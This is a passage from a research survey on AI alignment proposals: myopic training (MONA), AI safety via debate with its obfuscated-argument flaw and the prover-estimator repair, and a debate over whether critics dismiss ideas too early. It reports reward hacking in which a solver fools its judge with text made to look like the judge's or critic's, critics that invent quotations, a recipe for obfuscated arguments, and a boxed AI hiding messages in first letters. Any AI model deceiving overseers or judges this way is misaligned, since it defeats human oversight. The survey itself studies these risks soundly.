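Flattery and similar tricks are harder to spot. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations, using rewards from a model of people's preferences. In both cases, the reward kept rising after an independent measure of quality had begun to fall. Some tricks, such as asking several questions at once, appeared in both. Training on single replies did not eliminate the hacking in these trials. Farquhar and colleagues never claimed that it would,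 but their plan assumes that other methods can deal with the hacking that remains.

As of October 2026, it appears that no developer has announced using MONA to train a product and that no one has published a test of it on a realistic language-model agent. One commenter on the blog post asked why companies had not already adopted MONA if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about their reasons, but said he did not think any laboratory was competent enough to have already found every improvement he could suggest. He also noted that MONA often lowers the reward that developers can measure, which makes it look worse than ordinary training even when it is better.

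Something close to MONA was already in wide use, however. Lindner told Filan that training on human feedback is "kind of MONA already", because developers usually optimise one reply at a time for a person's approval. For an agent on a day-long research task, he imagined stopping it after an hour and asking whether its approach was good, instead of waiting to score the final result. Developers would want each step to be as long as is safe, since longer steps let the AI find better strategies. So they would need to know how much harm the AI could do in a single step, and how long a step their overseers could reliably judge.

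## AI safety via debate, redesigned after a demonstrated flaw

MONA depends on an overseer who can recognise a good step. Debate is meant to help the overseer by training a second AI to point out flaws in the first one's answer. Critics judged boxing and tool AI largely by argument alone, but the main objection to debate came from experiments. Researchers who wanted the method to work tested it with people and found a specific way for a debater to cheat.

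### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum game. Two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh each point once somebody raises it. The debaters follow a single line of disagreement until one of them has no good reply, rather than listing every argument for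 and against each place.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty should be the winning strategy, and training should push both AIs towards it. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim was true in a particular setting.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can handle only problems that are quick to solve. A judge who checks one AI's answers can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. A judge who watches two perfect debaters can, in theory, settle any problem in PSPACE, a much larger class that contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however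 long it takes.

For example, suppose a debater claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong half, the first debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. To settle the original claim, the judge only has to check the sums and test whether that number is prime.

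This works only if the opponent can identify which half is wrong. The theoretical result assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the opponent always could.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

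| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy when the liar could change its claim | Accuracy when the liar had to commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the honest program had to be able to beat all nine possible lies about an image. The experiment showed that honesty can have a large advantage, but the conditions were favourable because neither program could lie about a pixel and the honest one always knew the right answer. In most real arguments, the claims themselves can be false.

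### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong.

The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. Some debaters made a vague statement and later claimed it had meant whatever suited them. The remedy for AI debaters was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement. The opponent could later question this copy, which would not know how the debate had gone since.

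Other debaters exaggerated their confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time than one who honestly says 98%. The researchers therefore scored probabilities with a proper scoring rule, the kind Armstrong and O'Rorke used for their oracle.

Researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long and plausible but contain a fatal error that neither debater can find.

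Suppose a debater gives a 100-step argument that a bridge design is safe. Exactly one step is false, and the design is unsafe. The honest opponent knows this because similar bridges have collapsed, but neither debater knows which step is false. The opponent can only say that each step has about a 1% chance of being false.

If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a judge who examines one step at random will miss the error 99% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the judge must examine 90 steps, which is hardly easier than checking the whole argument. In an argument of a million steps, 90 random checks would find a single error less than 0.01% of the time.

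If the judge rejected every long argument whose opponent said it must contain a mistake somewhere, a dishonest opponent could defeat a sound argument by saying the same thing. Suppose the judge thinks a sound argument and an obfuscated one are equally likely, and checks 50 of the 100 steps without finding an error. A sound argument always passes this test, and an obfuscated one with a single flawed step passes half the time, so the chance that the argument is sound rises only to two thirds.

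Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for building such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the wrong answer. At least one of the two statements must be false, but it is hard to say which. The debater then defends each statement in the same way, and can continue indefinitely. In their example from formal logic, two rounds produce four statements, and exactly one of them is false.

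### How much the objection ruled out

Barnes and Christiano wrote that "we don't have a fix", but they called the problem a possibly important quantitative limitation and did not conclude that debate was useless. A judge could still trust an argument short enough to check, or one that would fail only if many of its steps were wrong. If the bridge argument needed at least 30 false steps to reach a false conclusion, checking five steps at random would have an 84% chance of finding a false one.

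They no longer hoped that debate could verify an argument of any length as long as a person could understand each step. They now expected it to reach only the smaller complexity class MA, roughly the problems for which the debaters could write out a complete argument that is quick to check. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that short or that robust. An expert's confidence often comes from long experience, which is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can verify.

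Christiano, who made the objection with Barnes, had helped to propose debate. They credited Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier, and added evidence that people could regularly create it in ordinary language. They said they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

That evidence shows that the original rules had a flaw, but it is less clear how often the flaw would matter. According to a reply under the post, the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. AI debaters might be better than people at finding them, or at hiding them.

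Other researchers treated the flaw as something to repair. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which set out Google DeepMind's plans in 2025, still listed obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem under active research.

### Prover-estimator debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives two requirements for a debate game. Answering honestly must be the best strategy for both debaters, and it must remain the best strategy when their computing power is realistically limited. The 2018 theory met only the first requirement.

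One way to meet both is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras had already designed such a debate, but it no longer lets the judge and debaters settle a huge argument by looking at a small part of it, which was the main attraction of the original.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes what each side does. One AI, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true and no longer has to find the error.

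1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the question into a few smaller claims that together would settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
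5. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to

s × (v − p).

Here p is the probability the estimator gave the current claim. In most rounds, v is 1 if the claim comes out true when its parts are drawn at random from the estimator's new probabilities, and 0 otherwise. In the last round, a person's judgement decides v. The prover sets s to +1 to indicate that p is too low, −1 that it is too high, and 0 that it is about right. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn from the estimator's first probability. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

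The prover therefore gains by exposing an error or contradiction by the estimator, but it must be able to identify the direction of the error. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest prover that loses a little early on can recover the loss when the estimator's mistake is exposed.

A simplified version of the bridge argument, in which the prover presents all 100 steps at once, shows why this helps. The estimator says that the design is unsafe and that exactly one step is false, with each step equally likely to be the false one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being true, but there is no chance that all of them are. This is consistent with the estimator's first answer, that the design is unsafe, so the prover can't catch it in a contradiction. If the estimator had treated the steps as independent, its figures would have implied a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the design was safe.

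The prover now has to choose a step. If it says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when the step is false. On average, it earns

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that 99% is too high. It could gain only if it knew where the error was, and by assumption it doesn't. The honest side can therefore defeat the argument without finding the error.

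In the real protocol, the prover would present only a few claims at a time, because the bound on the estimator's work includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims. This factor is 64 for two claims but more than a billion for ten. The prover could repeatedly split the 100 steps in half and reach a single step after about seven rounds.

### What the theorem guarantees and what it excludes

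The main theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest ones. If an honest prover knows the answer to every claim in its argument, and the argument is stable, it earns on average at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does. Here d is the number of levels into which the argument is divided, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Against any prover, there is also an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and limits the prover's average reward to about this amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 70% of the time can then earn only about 70% as much as one that is always right. Training that reaches the right equilibrium should therefore produce correct answers to nearly all questions.

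An argument is stable with a given ρ if an error of at most ε in the probability of each smaller claim changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, so if each study has a 4% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 16%.

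A chain of 100 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can completely overturn the conclusion. This is a problem when the bridge is safe and all 100 steps are correct, because a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before and insist that one unknown step is false. The honest prover can pick any step and correctly say that 99% is too low, but it earns only 0.01. For an argument with one level of division and a ρ of 4, the theorem guarantees at least 1/16, or 0.0625.

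The protocol therefore tends to reject sound but fragile arguments along with obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano had said that a judge could not tell the two apart, and the new design does not change that. It does answer their objection about safety, because a dishonest prover no longer benefits from obfuscation even if its argument is unstable. But it also gives up on some true conclusions, which limits its usefulness.

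How much this limits debate depends on how many important questions have at least one stable argument, which nobody knows. Long mathematical proofs often aren't stable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those with software. Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are more promising. Even then, the number of debates needed to produce a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, about 1,000 debates are needed if ρ is 4, and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

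The theorem also does not provide a way to train the estimator. The proof constructs a good estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

An earlier version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents another protocol, points out that the guarantees are weaker than those of earlier designs because they hold only on average. A system that is right about nearly every bridge could still be wrong about a particular one.

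### Does debate help a judge?

Most experiments with language models have used much simpler debates than the one in the theorem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Otherwise, it did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

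Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a possible reason. In their trials, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic played by the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the strong model argues for its solution without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

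| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes were too small to distinguish from chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent criticism.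 This is encouraging for checking answers with few resources, but it provides little support for the idea that long debates can settle questions that short ones can't.

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that judges might believe whatever they already wanted to hear, so Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' opinions before showing them a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When several people judged the same debate and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

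The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers and, with roughly 100 judges per experiment, not clearly better than guessing. About half of the judges were selected to start with a mistaken belief, which explains the low initial accuracy. Results for AI judges were inconsistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

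### Training with debate

The 2018 proposal was a training method, so the most relevant experiment is the one reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's opinion determined the reward, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

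In ordinary training, the model solved a problem and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text made to look as if it came from the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and then stayed there.

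| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers used as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with an ordinary AI judge and training on the correct answers. Its stability matters more than its two-point gain, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The model also learned to answer correctly despite an instruction to give wrong answers, since honest work was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to correct.

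The critic, however, was not especially honest. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit its criticisms to 150 words or fewer, and they think that without such limits, debate training probably produces critics that fool the judge by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, which it did not do in the trials by Elasky and colleagues.

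These results support the hope that competition can limit reward hacking, but they don't confirm that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a critic that wins with invented quotations can still make the solver more careful. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents a collection of solutions with labelled errors, points out that accuracy and win rates alone do not show whether debaters are finding real flaws or persuading the judge with bad arguments.

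### The untested repair

None of these experiments used an estimator, so they provide no direct evidence about prover-estimator debate. They also did not test the flaw it was designed to repair. Obfuscated arguments are dangerous because nobody can feasibly check every step, but a critic can usually read a maths solution from beginning to end. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment in which language models learn to make obfuscated arguments and an estimator learns to resist them.

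Such an experiment would also have to account for mistakes by the judge. The theorem assumes that a person judges the final, simple claim correctly. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, a prover could steer the debate towards it and earn a reward for a false answer. Splitting an argument into simpler claims should make such mistakes less common, but in the trials by Carro and colleagues, 42% of verdicts were wrong even after the judges had heard both sides. Those judges were assessing whole questions rather than the small final claims in the theorem, and nobody has measured how much more reliable people would be on such claims.

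## Whether the field rejects ideas too quickly

The researchers who found the flaw in debate wanted the method to work, and others soon tried to repair it. Critics of most other proposals have been less sympathetic, and around 2022 alignment researchers argued on LessWrong and related forums about whether those critics were giving up on ideas too soon.

### The case that critics dismiss ideas too early

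A commenter under *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* worried that researchers reject ideas because nobody can guarantee they will work, even when nobody has shown that they can't. If no idea comes with a guarantee, the field could abandon many proposals before developing them, as soon as somebody finds a way they might fail.

Quintin Pope went further and claimed that the reasons for dismissing ideas are often wrong. His example was a plan to reward an AI for making a person smile. He thought the plan was terrible and would probably fail, but said nobody had clearly explained what mechanism would guarantee failure. Such an explanation would be useful even to someone who had already decided against the plan, because it could suggest an improvement, which a general expectation of failure doesn't. For example, if the problem is that the AI could force people's faces into smiles,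 a reward that is harder to fake might work better.

Radford Neal worried that if a mentor answers each of a newcomer's ideas with a reason why it won't work, the newcomer may get used to accepting such reasons and never notice when one is mistaken. He thought people would find it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor. Wentworth replied that he gave the people he trained very little direct feedback, to keep them from deferring to him, and wanted them to look for holes in their own plans. Jan Kulveit suspected that alignment research had already suffered because too many people had learned to imagine Yudkowsky's objections and to think in a crude version of his terms.

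Adam Shimi, then at the alignment start-up Conjecture, defended flawed ideas more generally in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. He would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal, yet he thought the field was making progress, because research usually advances through ideas that are only partly right. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, for example, at first predicted the positions of the planets less well than the theory it replaced. Shimi went through seven alignment research programmes, explaining his doubts about each and what other researchers could learn from it.

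One commenter replied that many ideas that looked like garbage at first were garbage, and asked whether the good ones shared any feature people could have recognised at the time. The commenter also pointed out that a scientist can succeed by solving a different problem from the intended one, whereas alignment researchers need to solve alignment. Both replies weaken the historical argument. Copernicus is famous because he turned out to be right, so his example doesn't show how many unpromising theories deserved the same patience.

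Some researchers also complained that critics dismissed work without engaging with it. In a discussion with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shimi objected that Yudkowsky had written off almost the whole field, probably after reading only a few posts and papers. Shimi said other researchers had told him that critics had dismissed their results without comment. Soares partly supported this complaint when he admitted that he had not asked most of the people in his imaginary dialogues for feedback, because seeking feedback had delayed publication.

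Shimi later said he had written out of frustration and had stated impressions as facts. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that other people's research was worthless. After Bensinger's replies, he understood the claim to be that the research might be interesting but did not bring a solution much closer. Evan Hubinger similarly thought the "bad ideas" on Wentworth's list, such as training one AI to find problems in another's plans, were reasonable research topics but not solutions to alignment. Some of the dispute therefore comes from using "rejection" to mean both that an idea is far too weak to solve alignment and that it is not worth several years' work.

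### The case that most rejections are sound

Wentworth defended quick rejection mainly by arguing that one example of failure often stands for many others. Suppose a guard reads every message from a boxed AI, and a critic points out that the AI could hide instructions in the first letter of each sentence. Checking the first letters would not answer the critic, because the AI could use the last letters or word lengths instead. Wentworth expected advanced AI to bring many surprises, so he thought a plan that any surprise could defeat was certain to fail in practice. He thought newcomers often replied that the particular failure was unlikely, without asking what else it implied.

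He accepted that nobody could prove beyond doubt that an idea would fail, but did not think researchers needed proof to decide what to work on. He thought most of them should drop an idea that looked unlikely to succeed, leaving perhaps one or two people working on it in case everyone else was making the same mistake.

Soares judged plans more by what their success would achieve than by their chance of succeeding. He praised Wentworth's research into whether different minds form the same basic concepts because it could help people point a very capable AI at a chosen goal, though he expected the research to fail. He had less hope for plans that might achieve their stated aims but would leave the central problem unsolved. He compared the field to one that prepares for pandemics mainly by encouraging people to eat healthily to strengthen their immune systems.

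Soares also said that his view did not predict that language models would be hard to train to answer moral questions early on, so their success was not evidence against it. That fits his prediction of a sharp left turn, but it leaves few ways to show, before the turn, that he was wrong to reject a plan.

Richard Ngo's *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* begins with the history of science. Ngo observed that people who make a major breakthrough can usually explain the key insight, such as Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, so that listeners see at once why it would be important if true. He then looked for such insights behind existing alignment proposals. He was not persuaded by the claims that short-sighted agents can be capable without a reason to misbehave in the long term, or that developers will mostly combine narrow AI services.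 He had also become less impressed by the idea of breaking a difficult task into parts that people can supervise.

He thought weak insights were especially dangerous in alignment because the pressures that make an AI more intelligent also tend to make it misaligned. Without a powerful new insight, researchers who keep adjusting a proposal are more likely to reach a version "where you can no longer spot the flaw" than one that has no flaw.

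Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 proposals, only one of them sound, and reviewers find the flaw in 99% of the rest. About ten flawed proposals would pass along with the sound one, so a proposal that passed review would have only about a 9% chance of being sound. If 50 of the 1,000 were sound, the same reviewers would still pass about ten flawed ones, but 84% of the proposals that passed would be sound. Ngo's pessimism therefore depends on how rare sound proposals are, which neither he nor his critics could measure.

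Shimi thought Ngo's test would have eliminated many ideas that later led to breakthroughs, since an insight often looks compelling only after someone builds a theory around it. Ngo himself had named Turing machines, the abstract computers that underlie much of computer science, as a likely exception to his rule. He told Shimi that he too was a fan of productive mistakes, but he wanted researchers to say whether they had an insight that might solve alignment or merely the best direction they could think of. Shimi agreed that they should.

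Ngo added that he had spent a long time working through Hubinger's posts on myopia, and that he would have seen immediately why he disagreed if he had known which claim they rested on. Such a quick rejection would have been reasonable, but *MONA* does not rely on the claim he disputed, so someone who stopped thinking about myopia after rejecting Hubinger's version could easily have missed this more modest one.

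Later evidence showed that critics had been too pessimistic about whether AI would understand plain instructions, and that supporters of debate had been too optimistic about honest debaters. These errors support Pope's view that reasoning without experiments is difficult, but they don't show that researchers make more mistakes when they reject ideas than when they propose them.

### Who did the rejecting

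People who complain that "the field" rejects ideas too quickly assume that its members largely agree. Yudkowsky criticised three of the four families of ideas, which supports the suspicion that one school had a large influence. But in every case, other people continued the work.

| Idea | Prominent critics | People who continued the work |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Yudkowsky | Armstrong, Babcock, Yampolskiy |
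| Tool and oracle AI | Yudkowsky, Gwern | Armstrong, Drexler, Byrnes |
| Myopia | Yudkowsky, Ngo | Hubinger, Shah |
| Debate | Barnes, Christiano | Irving, Brown-Cohen |

The people in the last column were insiders. According to Bensinger, MIRI employed Hubinger and helped pay for Armstrong's research. Armstrong himself criticized tool AI while trying to make oracles safer.

Soares's complaint is further evidence that the field had not generally rejected these plans. He thought most alignment researchers were ignoring the problem he considered central and pursuing plans he expected to fail, which suggests that they had not accepted his judgement.

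The number of publications suggests the same. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the research consultancy Arb Research, covers the year to the end of November 2025. It lists 22 publications or other outputs on AI control, six on debate and two on Scientist AI. Its category "Make AI solve it", which includes debate, has 25 outputs. In 2022 Wentworth had called training an AI to help align AI the most common bad idea among people new to the field, and guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning began with some version of it.

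These counts are rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader found three titles in one section that a language model appeared to have invented. But only a very large error in the counts would change the conclusion that researchers were still pursuing these ideas.

Wentworth also counted training an AI on human feedback among the beginners' mistakes. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time workers, mostly at AI companies, were adjusting models' behaviour through feedback and similar methods. These companies had commercial reasons to want models that followed instructions, and the forum's low opinion of the method does not seem to have deterred them.

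Critics probably had more influence over people who were deciding whether to enter the field. Shimi said he had mentored three people who thought they needed advanced mathematics to contribute, because MIRI's best-known research was so mathematical. He also said that MIRI's attitude had put off machine learning researchers. Bensinger disputed his description of that attitude, and nobody has measured how many people it discouraged. At most, this evidence shows that a few prominent critics narrowed what some newcomers tried.

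### The ideas that stayed dead

This report covers boxing, tool and oracle AI, myopic training and debate only because something like each of them came back after being rejected, so they are poor evidence of what usually happens to rejected ideas. Estimating how often critics are wrong would also require counting the rejected ideas that never returned.

Let D be the number of rejected ideas that stayed dead, and f the share of them that deserved more work. If critics were wrong about all four revived ideas, the overall rate of wrongful rejection is

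(4 + f × D) / (4 + D).

The rate varies enormously with these two unknown numbers.

| Ideas that stayed dead | None deserved more work | 10% deserved more work | 30% deserved more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 16 | 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 96 | 4% | 14% | 33% |

If all 96 ideas that were never revived deserved rejection, critics were right about 96 of the 100 ideas they rejected. If 30% of those 96 deserved more work, critics were wrong about a third of the 100, and most of their mistakes are still undiscovered. The four revivals are consistent with either case.

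The four rejections should not all count as mistakes, either. AI control is a much more modest proposal than boxing was, so its success would not show that critics were wrong about boxing a superintelligence. The flaw in debate was real, and finding it led to a better design. If only one of the four rejections was wrong, and the 96 ideas that were never revived were rightly rejected, the rate of mistaken rejections falls to 1%.

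No existing list supplies the missing count. The first of these surveys, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, indexed active research. The 2025 edition has a "Graveyard" section, but according to *Methodology*, it is for research programmes known to be inactive. A programme can end without anyone having refuted it, because its founder takes another job or its money runs out. *Methodology* also notes that technical critiques are "somewhat rare", so many ideas may disappear through neglect rather than rejection.

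Many other abandoned ideas would never appear on such a list. In the summer of 2022 Wentworth trained about a dozen people, and most of them changed problem or strategy several times. That programme alone could have produced more abandoned ideas than the four families discussed here, although many would be duplicates if newcomers start with the same few. A fairer test would follow every proposal from a particular year, including the forgotten ones.

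Critics may have been right about every original proposal. But if they meant that nobody should work on anything similar, they were wrong in at least some cases, because modified versions have produced useful experiments and theorems.

### Did rejection cause the delay?

More than 20 years passed between the first AI-box game and the AI control research of the 2020s. Critics may have caused some of that delay, but AI systems were also too limited to need much control. Even GPT-4 was unreliable at tasks that took a skilled person a few minutes, and a company has little reason to design elaborate safeguards for an AI that cannot yet do the work.

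Boxing and tool AI seem to have been delayed mostly by the lack of capable language models, not by rejection. If rejection had been the main obstacle, researchers who ignored it should have made much faster progress than everyone else. Armstrong, Yampolskiy and Drexler ignored it and produced protocols, proofs, arguments and a small experiment on oracles, but none of them could test a general-purpose AI that wrote software while trying to deceive its supervisors.

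The surveys fit this explanation. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes a continuing turn towards control instead of alignment, which its compilers had first noted the year before, soon after chatbots became popular. The timing does not prove it, because public interest and the number of researchers were also growing.

The same review raises the possibility that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, is the "revenge of factored cognition". Factored cognition means splitting a hard problem into steps small enough for limited thinkers to handle. If o1 counts as its return, the idea came back mainly because it improved a product, rather than because critics changed their minds.

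The history of MONA is more mixed. Christiano described approval-directed agents in 2014, Ngo and Shah debated myopic training in 2020, and the MONA experiments appeared in 2025. The MONA team's early trouble with realistic tasks is the most direct evidence that researchers were waiting for better language models.

The Camera Dropbox experiment needed no language model, so researchers could have run something like it in 2014 and had evidence about flawed rewards before the 2020 dispute. The delay therefore wasn't due to a lack of better models. Ngo's objections may have discouraged people, but Shah had not accepted them and did not publish such an experiment for years either. Perhaps he was busy with other work, or nobody had thought of a suitable test.

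Debate was never neglected for long. Five years passed between the report of its flaw and the prover-estimator design. The new theorem did not require a language model and its authors had not given up on debate, so the delay was most likely due to the difficulty of the mathematics.

Publication and funding records cannot show how much of the delay was due to rejection. Arb Research's surveys began in 2023, after most of the rejections, so they offer no earlier period for comparison. The surveys listed about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the compilers say they also searched harder. They estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have raised the count to only 360 in 2025. The 2024 edition includes some funding estimates, many of them blank or vague, and the 2025 edition does not collate public funding figures.

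Rejecting ideas may have delayed precautions more than it delayed research. AI companies did not need a new discovery to restrict their models' internet access. Some participants in the boxing debate recall that safety researchers largely stopped asking companies to do this. If they are right, critics who correctly argued that a box would not hold a superintelligence may have helped discourage a useful safeguard for weaker systems.

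### The cost of each mistake

People who disagree about how often critics are wrong might still agree about what to do, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. A simple rule is to pursue an idea if

p × V > C,

where p is its chance of success, V the value of success and C the cost of the work, including whatever the same people could have achieved elsewhere. An idea with a 2% chance of success and a value of 1,000 is worth 20 on average. If it costs 5 to pursue, rejecting it wastes an expected gain of 15. An idea with a 50% chance and a value of 8 is worth only 4, so it is not worth the same cost. A low chance of success is therefore not enough to justify rejecting an idea when the stakes are as high as they may be in alignment.

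Wentworth's advice to leave one or two people on an unlikely idea can follow from the same rule. Suppose the idea has a 2% chance of being workable and, if it is, each researcher who tries it has an independent 50% chance of making it work. If success is worth 1,000, the first researcher adds an expected 10, the second 5 and the third 2.5. If each could add 4 by working on something else, only the first two should work on the idea.

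The argument for trying many unlikely ideas is strongest when they would fail for different reasons. Soares wrote that a hundred largely uncorrelated research programmes would make him more hopeful, even if he expected each one to fail. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if they all depended on the same assumption, and it had a 10% chance of being true, the chance of any success could not exceed 10%. Wentworth opposed funding nearly everyone who wanted to try alignment research because he thought newcomers' ideas were too similar to count as separate bets.

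A wrongly rejected idea can be revived, but possibly too late. In 2022 Shimi thought researchers might have five to 15 years to solve alignment, so dropping a good idea for five years would use up anywhere from a third of that time to all of it. On the other hand, a sound rejection frees people to do more useful work. One commenter on Shimi's essay pointed out that mathematicians have learned to stop looking for certain solutions by proving that none exist, and wanted at least a few alignment researchers to attempt similar proofs. None of the objections to these four ideas included a proof that every version must fail.

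Pursuing a bad idea may do harm beyond wasting researchers' time. In a discussion about whether people give up on alignment ideas too easily, one commenter cited public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The idea was counterintuitive and worth persisting with, but the commenter said all the earliest methods in use turned out to be breakable. A nearly correct alignment method could be worse than none if it made people feel safe enough to build or release a dangerous AI.

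In Soares's survey, Bensinger raised the related concern that calling present-day image classifiers "aligned" could create a false sense of progress on the much harder problem of aligning AGI. A critic of the annual surveys thought their length alone would fool people into believing the field had achieved a lot.

The rule can include this danger. Let q be the chance that an idea fails but people rely on it anyway, and H the harm that would result. The idea is then worth pursuing only if

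p × V > C + q × H.

With p at 2%, V at 1,000 and C at 5, the idea's expected value is 20, which is more than 5, so it was worth pursuing. Adding a 10% chance of misplaced trust that would do harm of 200 raises the right-hand side to 25, and the idea is no longer worth pursuing. If clear warnings cut that chance to 2%, the right-hand side falls to 9 and the idea is worth pursuing again.

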